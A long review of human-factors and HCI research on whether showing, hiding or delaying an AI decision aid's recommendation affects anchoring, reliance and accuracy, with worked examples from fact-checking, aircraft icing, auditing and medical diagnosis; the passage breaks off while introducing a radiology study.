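# Withholding an AI system's final recommendation from the person who decides: effects on anchoring, persuasion and accuracy

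## What a decision aid can show and what it can leave out

A decision aid is a tool, now usually software, that helps a person decide something and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include a program that marks a chest scan as suspicious for a radiologist and a chatbot that a lawyer consults about a contract. Most decision aids give an answer, which researchers call the recommendation, prediction, label or verdict. A designer can instead hide the answer and have the same system show only material that bears on the question. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines, much of it in cockpits and control rooms) were already comparing the two designs around 1990. Which design leads to better decisions depends a good deal on how often the recommendation is right and on what people do when it is wrong.

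### The layers of an output

Suppose a user gives a fact-checking assistant the sentence "The summit of Mount Everest is the point on the Earth's surface farthest from the Earth's centre." The assistant searches the web and gets a list of pages. It extracts two quotations from them, one giving Everest's height above sea level (8,849 metres) and one about Chimborazo, a volcano in Ecuador. It then generates reasoning that the Earth bulges at the equator and Chimborazo stands almost on the equator, so Chimborazo's summit is about two kilometres farther from the Earth's centre than Everest's, despite being much lower above sea level. Finally, it gives a recommendation, "False", and a confidence, say 95%.

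A designer can remove these layers, starting with the last. The confidence percentage goes first because it is meaningless without the answer it refers to.

| Version of the assistant | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Everything | Search results, two quotations, the reasoning, "False", 95% |
| Without the confidence | Search results, two quotations, the reasoning, "False" |
| Without the recommendation | Search results, two quotations, the reasoning |
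| Without the reasoning | Search results, two quotations |
| Without the quotations | Search results |
| No assistant | The sentence about Everest |

Researchers have run a similar fact-checking experiment, removing one layer at a time. The system's influence drops unevenly down the table. Deleting the word "False" does almost nothing here, because anyone who reads the reasoning knows the answer. Quotations can sway readers even when they look neutral, because software picked them. If it had picked only the one about Everest's height, many readers would have called the sentence true. Even the order of the search results can influence readers. So "withholding the recommendation" can mean withholding a great deal or hardly anything, and a result for one of these screens does not automatically hold for the next one down.

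In this report, "explanation" means material about why the system arrived at "False", and "evidence" means material about the question itself, in this case mountains and the shape of the Earth. Real outputs mix the two. The paragraph of reasoning above explains the recommendation, but it also contains a fact (the bulge) that a user could check and use regardless of what the system concluded.

### Anchoring

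The usual reason for hiding a recommendation is that people who see an answer early tend to stay near it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this anchoring and demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants saw where the wheel stopped, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

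Yocco (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, argues that any product that displays a recommendation before its users have formed a view repeats this experiment on them. For example, a user who would have priced something at $120 but finds $150 already filled in will probably settle at around $135 (these prices are illustrative, not measured). Yocco adds that warning people about anchoring does not get rid of it. If this is right, training is a poor substitute for changing what the screen shows.

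The wheel carried no information about Africa, so any move towards its number was a mistake, but a decent system's recommendation does carry information, and a person who moves from $120 towards $150 may be doing the sensible thing. Yocco grants that if the right price is $150, a user who ends up at $140 has made a better decision because of the anchor. A decision close to the recommendation therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Anchoring does harm when the recommendation is wrong, and the harm is worst in jobs where the person is there to catch the system's errors, because the reviewer starts from the output under review.

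An answer like "False" has no scale to slide along, but anchoring could still work by changing what users pay attention to. In Yocco's account of early recommendations, users attend more to data that agree with the recommendation and less to data that contradict it. In the Everest case, a user who sees a mistaken "True" at the top of the screen might read that Everest is 8,849 metres high, take that as enough support, and stop before reading about Chimborazo.

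### Reliance, and what to compare it with

The vocabulary for these failures also comes from human factors. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse", which included failures of monitoring as well as biased decisions. Writers on AI now use "over-reliance" more narrowly. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, defines it as accepting a system's recommendations even when they are wrong, out of unwarranted trust, and under-reliance as rejecting them even when they are right, out of unwarranted distrust. Including trust in these definitions makes them harder to apply in experiments, because it is much easier to count people's answers than to establish why they gave them.

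It is cleaner to define over-reliance and under-reliance by the answers alone. Over-reliance means giving the system's answer when the system is wrong, as when the assistant displays "True" for the false Everest sentence and the user answers "true". Under-reliance means giving a different answer when the system is right, as when the assistant displays "False" for the same sentence and the user answers "true".

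Neither count is very informative without the unassisted baseline, which is how people perform on the same cases with no AI help. Suppose 100 people see only the Everest sentence and 60 of them wrongly answer "true". If 65 out of a comparable 100 answer "true" after seeing a mistaken "True" from the AI, the over-reliance rate is 65%, but the recommendation accounts for only about five of those answers.

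Complementary performance, the most demanding of the four notions, means that the human and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. For example, a user might get 70 sentences in 100 right, the assistant 80, and the two together 85. If the two together got 78, the assistant would have helped the user get more right, but using the assistant alone would have produced more correct answers.

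### Status displays and command displays

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out the standard framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They wanted an objective basis for that decision, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work. Their model divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these stages to a different degree.

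In the truth-checking assistant, analysis and selection are nearly the same step, because the user's whole job is to say "true" or "false". They are separate in a cockpit, where a status display shows what state the aircraft is in and a command display recommends what the pilot should do about it.

In an early study from 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared giving people information with giving them a recommendation in a simulated air-defence task, where they had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. When the aid was reliable, people did about as well with information on the aircraft's identity as with a recommendation. When it was unreliable, performance fell more among the people given a recommendation.

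The better-known experiment concerns ice on aircraft. Ice can form on the wings or the tailplane. A wing stall calls for nearly the opposite control inputs to a tailplane stall, so a pilot who mistakes the location of the ice can make matters worse. Pilots also have poor evidence of where the ice is. In a survey of regional airline pilots by the Smart Icing Systems project in the United States, 93% of the 386 respondents said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports the survey and the design of the experiment. The findings on the two displays come from *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001).

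Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice set in, and whether the autopilot was on.

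Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, without separating the two displays. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls on about 39% of approaches, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided rate, because inaccurate information raised the stall rate far more than accurate information lowered it. These are rough estimates from a small sample.

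Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful on command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the designer can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

This is evidence for withholding the recommendation, though each group had only nine pilots. It also suggests that withholding may achieve little by itself. The status display did not recommend any action, but pilots who used it performed below the baseline when it was wrong. "Ice on the tailplane" is also a conclusion, reached before any recommendation, and a pilot who accepts it when it is false will make the wrong control inputs even if they reason correctly from there. Software that selects quotations for a reader can fail in the same way.

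Based on the same experiment, Bragg and colleagues also think that showing the recommendation, in a command display, may be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once to something like a stall, even if some of the responses will be wrong. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall on the approach to a runway is both urgent and very dangerous, so their advice does not settle which display is better in that situation.

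Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that models that sort displays by stage may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should move away from constrained, artificial situations. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) takes a step in that direction by testing 32 professional pilots in realistic scenarios in which they might have to divert to another airport. It compared recommendations with "continuous support", which helps pilots as they work from the information towards a choice. Continuous support allowed pilots to think further beyond the limits of the system. But pilots were faster when they had continuous support and recommendations together, which is evidence against treating the two as alternatives.

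### Hiding, replacing or delaying the recommendation

A designer who suspects the recommendation is doing harm can hide it and leave everything else in place. For the Everest sentence, this means deleting "False" and "95%" and keeping the reasoning. This is the easiest change to make, but as the table shows, the system produced the reasoning to support one answer, so the user still gets a one-sided case and can usually tell which answer it supports.

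Replacing the recommendation with evidence is more work. Miller describes the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion, however unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you bring up. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence, but their preference doesn't show which friend would help them decide better. If a user were judging whether Everest is the world's tallest mountain, a Prudence-like assistant would have to present the best evidence that it is (no summit is higher above sea level) and the evidence that it isn't, and leave the user to weigh them. Miller proposes this approach only for decisions with medium or high stakes that people face infrequently and have time to think about.

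The designer can also delay the recommendation, so that the user records an answer before seeing "False". Yocco favours this where the user's independence matters, arguing that people's own estimates compete with the system's as anchors, but concedes that the extra step may not be worthwhile for routine decisions. A person's own first answer can also mislead. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and did not adjust far enough from the result. A user who has just typed "true" about Everest could likewise stick to it when a correct "False" appears, in which case the delay would have reduced over-reliance but increased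 under-reliance.

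## Checking whether the recommendation is swaying people

Suppose an AI tool flags an invoice as fraudulent, and an auditor reviews the invoice and agrees. The flag may have changed her answer, or she may have reached the same answer without it. Even if the flag did change her answer, changing it may have been sensible. A researcher who only counts how often people agree with a system cannot tell these cases apart.

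### Four reasons to agree

The auditor may have anchored on "fraudulent". If so, someone who sees the flag before forming a view should end up closer to it than someone who forms a view first. Extra time should reduce the anchor's influence, because adjusting away from it takes effort. People should also be influenced when the number or answer they see carries no information, as they were with the wheel of fortune.

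She may instead be deferring to the tool because she believes it is more accurate than she is. If the tool is right 85% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, it makes sense for her to follow it when she is unsure. If people are deferring, their agreement should rise and fall with how accurate they think the tool is, and they should agree most on cases where their own evidence is weak. They should also stop following the tool if they learn that it was guessing.

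The reviewer may instead have followed the AI's flag because she barely read the invoice. Someone who uses flags to save effort spends less time on a case and opens fewer documents when there is a flag. She is likely to check more carefully when a mistake has consequences for her, but extra time won't help if she spends it waiting instead of checking.

Alternatively, she may have read every line but accepted weaker evidence of fraud than she would have without the tool. If her evidence threshold has dropped in this way, she will catch more frauds but also accuse more honest suppliers, and she will be no better or worse at telling the two apart. If it has dropped for all invoices, she will also be more likely to see fraud in those the tool has passed as clean, whereas anchoring and deference would both pull her towards "clean".

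These accounts overlap, because adjusting away from an anchor is tiring and a person who stops early also saves effort. Some psychologists regard stopping early as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. Still, whether to hide the flag depends on which account is right. Hiding it makes sense if the flag is pulling the auditor away from an answer she could have reached herself, but will make her less accurate if she is deferring to a better-informed source.

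### More time, more disagreement

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether extra time reduces anchoring. They asked 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as study hours and past failures, and a simple statistical model's prediction. They first practised on 15 students, seeing the correct answer and the model's prediction after each guess. They then judged 36 more in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and could not move on until the time ran out.

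The researchers tried to induce anchoring by telling participants that the AI was 85% accurate and choosing practice cases on which it achieved that accuracy. In the test, the predictions shown were only 58% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. These eight "probe" cases mattered most because participants should have known enough to catch the mistakes.

Participants disagreed with the AI on 48% of the probes when they had 10 seconds and on 67% when they had 25. In the other cases they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

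They justify using agreement as a measure of anchoring with a formula. To decide between "pass" and "fail", a person combines the student's record, the AI's prediction and whatever they expected beforehand:

odds of a pass = (evidence from the record)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each piece of evidence is measured by how many times more likely that record or prediction would be for a student who passes than for one who fails. A rational person has all three exponents at 1. An anchored person gives the AI's prediction too much weight, so its exponent, β, is above 1. Raising β makes agreement with the AI more likely, so Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of a high β.

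But people also agree with the AI more often when they think it is more accurate, even if β stays at 1. If the AI is right 85% of the time on both passes and fails, its prediction carries odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, and a rational person should disagree only when the other evidence points more strongly the other way. At the true accuracy of 58%, the odds are only 1.4 to 1, and a β of about 5 would be needed to turn 1.4 into 5.7. So a participant who believed the researchers and reasoned perfectly would give the same answers as one who knew the AI's real accuracy and was severely anchored.

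In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information that was meant to deceive them, and thinks the AI's answer is better described as a prior than as an anchor. He adds that how often people disagree with the AI doesn't show whether they start at its answer and adjust or defer unless something looks clearly wrong, because in both cases they will disagree more often if they have longer to look.

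Collins also finds the statistical evidence weak. Rastogi and colleagues report only one test of the effect of time, a regression in which disagreement rises by one percentage point per second. The 95% confidence interval, 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, barely excludes zero. The researchers did not pre-register the analysis (commit to it before collecting the data), and Collins points out that because the data are not public, nobody can check whether another reasonable analysis gives the same result.

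A simpler problem is that nobody in this experiment worked without the AI. With only two possible answers, disagreeing with a wrong prediction means getting the case right, so the rise from 48% to 67% might just mean that people judge students better in 25 seconds than in 10.

The second experiment, with 479 people, did include an unassisted baseline. This time the AI used seven facts about each student and participants saw ten, so they had information the AI lacked. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who worked alone for 25 seconds got 61.8% right, while people who had the same amount of time and also saw the AI's prediction got 37.5% right. This is good evidence that the predictions changed people's answers. Another group, which also had 25 seconds and learned that the AI's confidence was low, got 43.8% right, still far below the people who had no AI.

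Over all the cases, though, the predictions reduced accuracy very little. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time, the AI 60%, and the four groups with the AI between 61% and 61.9%. People gained roughly as much when the AI was right as they lost when it was wrong. Collins argues that some loss was unavoidable, because people can be sure of never being misled only if they ignore every prediction, including the right ones. He reads the results as showing that whenever people followed fewer wrong predictions, they also followed fewer right ones.

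He suspects that if the AI had really been 85% accurate, the experiment would have shown people following it too little. He supports this with a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. That result is a good reason not to assume that people are too compliant, but it doesn't quite establish that they are too independent, because a team can also do worse if the person follows the AI about as often as they should but on the wrong cases.

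### One experiment, two conclusions

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested anchoring's other prediction, that order matters. They asked 531 online participants to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts would be arrested again within three years. For each offender, participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no answer. After judging 14 cases without help, they judged 25 with a risk assessment tool whose accuracy was about 66%. In the anchoring condition, the tool's estimate appeared with the offender's profile. In the non-anchoring condition, participants gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the estimate (a human-first design).

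People who saw the estimate at the outset ended up an average of 16.1 percentage points away from it, compared with 13.3 for people who had answered first. Anchoring should have brought them closer. The two groups' yes-or-no answers were about equally accurate, at 57.4% and 57.6%. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that participants did not anchor on the tool.

The tool may still have influenced people. In the non-anchoring condition, where people answered before seeing the tool's estimate, their first estimates were 18.8 points away from it. Compared with that baseline, showing the estimate at the outset seems to have brought people about 3 points closer to the tool, and showing it afterwards more than 5. Perhaps someone who has just entered 30% and then sees 50% is inclined to choose a number in between, while someone who sees the 50% first has no earlier answer to combine it with. Participants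 who answered first also reported revising their risk estimates more often (in 59% of cases, against 36%), and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that recording an answer may have made them more aware of the tool's influence. They changed only about 10% of their yes-or-no answers, so a researcher who had collected only those answers would have concluded that people hardly used the tool.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, re-analysed the same experiment and reached a different conclusion about the two conditions. They object to judging reliance by whether the AI was right in each case, since nobody can know that when deciding. They define the reliance level as how often a person goes with the AI when their own answer differs from it. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who can choose only between those two answers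 but knows how likely each is to be right, given everything on the screen.

Suppose an auditor and her tool disagree about 100 invoices. The tool is right on 80% of the 60 routine invoices and 30% of the 40 unusual ones. She gets 60 right if she always follows the tool and 40 if she always follows her own judgment, so the baseline is 60, the better of the two. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on the routine invoices and the auditor on the unusual ones, and gets 76 right. The right reliance level is then 60% of disagreements, and combining the two can add at most 16 correct answers to the baseline.

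An auditor can fall short of 76 in two ways. If she follows the tool on 80 invoices, she can get at most 68 right, by following it on all the routine ones and half the unusual ones. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall of eight *reliance loss*. If she follows the tool on 60 invoices picked at random, she can expect to get only 52 right. She does worse than if she had always followed the tool, even though she follows it the right number of times. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*, and it comes from not knowing which cases to trust the tool on. They divide both losses by the largest possible gain, here 16, to compare experiments.

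In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, people who answered before seeing the tool's estimate had less reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but slightly more discrimination loss. Forming a view first therefore seems to have helped people use the tool about as much as they should, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. The best achievable scores differed slightly between the two conditions, so Guo and colleagues argue that the near-identical raw accuracies are not directly comparable.

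The two conclusions can be reconciled. The tool was more accurate than the participants, so people who moved closer to its estimates may have been moving towards the right amount of reliance. If so, the people in the anchoring condition were giving the tool too little attention, as Collins expected, and were not anchored to it.

A weakness of the re-analysis is that it requires each person's independent answer. People in the anchoring condition never gave one for the cases they judged with the tool, so the calculation needs a stand-in. Guo and colleagues report that a second method of analysis agreed, but their one sentence comparing the two groups' reliance loss seems to favour the anchoring condition. Choosing a design on this result alone would be unwise.

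### Separating ability from willingness to say yes

None of these measures shows whether the tool has made the auditor more willing to call an invoice fraudulent. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, is designed for this and uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of fraudulent invoices that she calls fraudulent, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest ones that she calls fraudulent.

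The theory supposes that every invoice arouses some amount of suspicion. Honest invoices vary along a bell curve, and fraudulent ones along a second bell curve that sits further to the right. The auditor says "fraud" whenever her suspicion passes a certain line. The distance between the two curves is her sensitivity, d′, and the position of her line is the criterion, c, which is her evidence threshold:

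d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Z(50%) is 0, Z(80%) is about 0.84 and Z(20%) is about −0.84. When c is 0, the line sits midway between the curves. A positive c means she is cautious about saying "fraud", and a negative c means she says it readily.

Take two auditors, Ana and Ben. Ana catches 80% of frauds and wrongly accuses 20% of honest suppliers, so her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and her c is 0. Ben catches 90% of frauds but wrongly accuses 34% of honest suppliers.

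| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy if half are frauds | Accuracy if one in ten is a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 | 78% | 68% |

Ben is as good as Ana at telling fraud from honest business, but he needs less evidence to accuse a supplier. If half the invoices are fraudulent, a small experiment would probably miss the difference in their accuracy, although Ben accuses 14 more of every hundred honest suppliers. When fraud is rare, as it usually is, his low threshold makes him clearly less accurate than Ana. If nine invoices in ten were fraudulent, he would be more accurate than her, at about 88%. Whether a lower threshold is a mistake therefore depends on how common fraud is and on how bad it is to miss a fraud compared with accusing an innocent supplier.

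### Same accuracy, different mistakes

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to compare showing a recommendation with withholding it. In the withholding condition, which was hypothesis-driven like Prudence, the friend Miller imagines, people could explore the evidence but the AI did not recommend an answer.

In the experiment, 290 people in the UK solved puzzles full of misleading clues. Each puzzle showed them 16 words, and they judged whether a particular theme was present. If they thought it was, they picked out the words that supported it. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI assistance used outputs that the language model GPT-4 had generated in advance, and the researchers calibrated it to be 70% accurate. Benk and Miller randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. The last column of the table gives the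 difference in c from people with no AI, where a negative number means a lower threshold.

| Condition | What participants had besides the puzzle | Difference in c |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | |
| Recommendation | The AI's yes-or-no answer | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | The answer, an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | The answer and a way to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
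| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty to explore, no answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the conditions, but the threshold was lower in all three conditions with a recommendation. In the two of these without an exploration tool, the threshold also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, which Benk and Miller call a "moving anchor". They found no such fall in the control or hypothesis-driven conditions. Sensitivity improved with practice in every condition, and most in the hypothesis-driven one.

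People in the hypothesis-driven condition, who were not shown a recommendation, spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. This fits the idea that people use recommendations to save effort, but the slower group also had more material to look through, so the difference can't all be attributed to extra thinking.

Benk and Miller take the results as a reason to prefer designs that keep people's thresholds stable. The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, because the hypothesis-driven condition also lowered the threshold a little, by 0.09 with a standard error of 0.06. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03, a range that includes the 0.19 fall in the recommendation condition. The experiment found no clear shift without a recommendation, but it doesn't rule one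 out.

The people with no AI were also very cautious, with a c of about 1.16. A fall of 0.34 from there leaves people at 0.82, still reluctant to say that a theme is present. In this task, the recommendations therefore moved people closer to a neutral threshold. A lower threshold is alarming for the forensic analyst Benk and Miller have in mind, who might name the wrong suspect, but the same shift could be welcome in screening for a treatable disease.

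This short paper covers one kind of word puzzle, with lay participants and only ten puzzles in each phase. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, each answer on those five would change a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Benk and Miller also write that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task did better than those who knew less but had similar thresholds. But these experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, and trained forensic analysts might behave differently.

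A fall in c does not prove that anyone has started to accept weaker evidence, because copying some of the AI's answers can also lower c by moving a person's hit and false alarm rates towards the AI's. For example, a cautious person might spot 40% of themes and give false alarms on 5% of the puzzles without one, which makes c about 0.95. She then gets an AI with 70% hits and 30% false alarms, copies its answer on a random quarter of the puzzles, and judges the rest exactly as before. Her hit rate becomes 47.5% and her false alarm rate about 11%. Her c falls to about 0.64, nearly as large a drop as the biggest one in the experiment, while her accuracy hardly changes (67.5% before, 68.1% after).

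Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by calculating c separately for cases where the AI recommends yes and cases where it recommends no. If people have become generally more willing to say yes, c should be below the unassisted baseline in both sets. If they are anchoring on the AI's recommendation or deferring to it, c should be below the baseline when the AI recommends yes and above it when the AI recommends no.

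## What explanations add when the recommendation is shown

Suppose the auditor's tool flags an invoice as fraudulent and explains that the supplier changed its bank account two weeks before sending the invoice. The auditor might look into the change, find that the supplier had simply switched banks, and reject the flag. Or she might find the reason plausible and accept the flag more readily than if the tool had given no reason.

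Designers usually add explanations in the hope that people will check them, which should make people follow the tool more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. But an explanation can also persuade people to accept the answer on the screen, which should make them follow the tool more often whether it is right or wrong. Average accuracy isn't enough to tell these effects apart, because if a tool is right four times in five, anything that makes it more convincing will probably raise accuracy, even if nobody checks anything. The useful results therefore separate the cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong.

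Explanations are likely to work as arguments for the recommendation, because even a mistaken flag usually has some facts in its favour. If a system wrongly flags a supplier for changing its bank account, an auditor who checks only whether the account changed will find that it did and may not notice the mistake.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

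### Right answers and wrong answers

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 points among five possible drugs according to how likely each was to be the right treatment. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and could move the points. About half the students saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw medical reasoning for it. Putting more points on the right drug earned more money for the student and for a patients' charity. The model was right on 73.4% of the cases in the question bank, while the students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help.

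Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points on the right drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points. Even so, the most accurate of the four groups reached 72.1%, slightly below the AI's score.

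The effect depended heavily on what the student had thought before seeing the advice:

| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students switch from wrong answers to right ones, but also from right answers to wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, though, most of the drop in accuracy came from the recommendation itself. These averages imply that students' first choices on those cases were probably right near 30% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 14% with the recommendation alone, and adding an explanation lowered it by another five points.

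Some of that loss was unavoidable, as Collins argued about the pass-or-fail predictions. Khanna and colleagues model a student as multiplying the weight on the recommended drug by two factors:

new weight = old weight × (how much the recommendation should count) × e^(λq)

The middle factor comes from the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 73% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name any of the other four drugs, the student should multiply the weight on its choice by 0.73 ÷ (0.27 ÷ 4), or about 10.8, and then rescale all the weights to add up to 100. In the last factor, q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. Without an explanation, this factor is 1.

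Suppose a student puts 60 points on the right drug and 10 on each of the others. If the AI recommends one of the wrong drugs, she should end up with only about 30 points on the right one, 30 fewer than she started with, even if she reasons perfectly. If a good-sounding explanation makes the last factor 1.5, she will end up with about 24, which is another six fewer.

The model assumes that q is the same, on average, for right and wrong recommendations, because a language model can write fluently in favour of either. The results fit this assumption but don't prove it. Khanna and colleagues estimated how accurate each student thought the AI was from how far the student moved their points. Explanations raised this figure from 83.9% to 88.2% when the AI was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Explanations of wrong answers may have been a little less convincing than those of right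 answers, but they still did harm.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found the same pattern among lay people. Their study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a new title, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by a language model. The table shows how each version changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without AI.

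| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Compared with showing the answer and confidence alone, adding the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the explanation would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but it would still lower accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, which may include melanomas.

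The written explanations rarely contained made-up details. Xu and colleagues found that they tended to cite real diagnostic criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and its explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a lay person who checked the mole would probably have agreed that it was lopsided.

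### More agreement, but not clearly more accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how the style of an explanation affects people's decisions. Their 320 online participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants saw only these, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

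The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and be less accurate. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but only the neutral style produced a significant increase over the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, slowed people down and seem to have put some of them off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

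A later, exploratory analysis suggests why. Participants had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, since they followed the right ones more often. But with explanations they followed more of the wrong predictions, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones.

Even so, if people became equally more likely to follow right and wrong predictions, accuracy should have improved. Suppose an AI is right on 70 cases out of 100 and people become ten percentage points more likely to follow it on every case. They gain seven correct answers and lose three. For accuracy to stay the same, the increase would have to be more than twice as large on the wrong predictions as on the right ones. Alternatively, accuracy may have risen slightly, and the experiment, with 40 people in each group, was too small to detect it. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from explanations,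 but it doesn't rule out a small one.

Professionals and volunteers who screen proposals seem to respond similarly. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to an innovation challenge. An earlier version of the paper describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Evaluators worked either without AI, with only a recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, the rationales increased reliance on the AI. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a press account of the experiment, the rationales made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make decisions more accurate.

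No fact about a young company settles whether an evaluator was right to reject it, so the experiment used four experts' judgments as the benchmark. Some "wrong" decisions may therefore have been reasonable disagreements with the experts. Lane and colleagues also report signs that rationales may lead evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. An organisation would struggle to notice such mistakes, because it rarely learns what became of the proposals it turned down.

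### Specialists who did better with explanations

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses freely instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone. The other three received output from GPT-4 in different formats:

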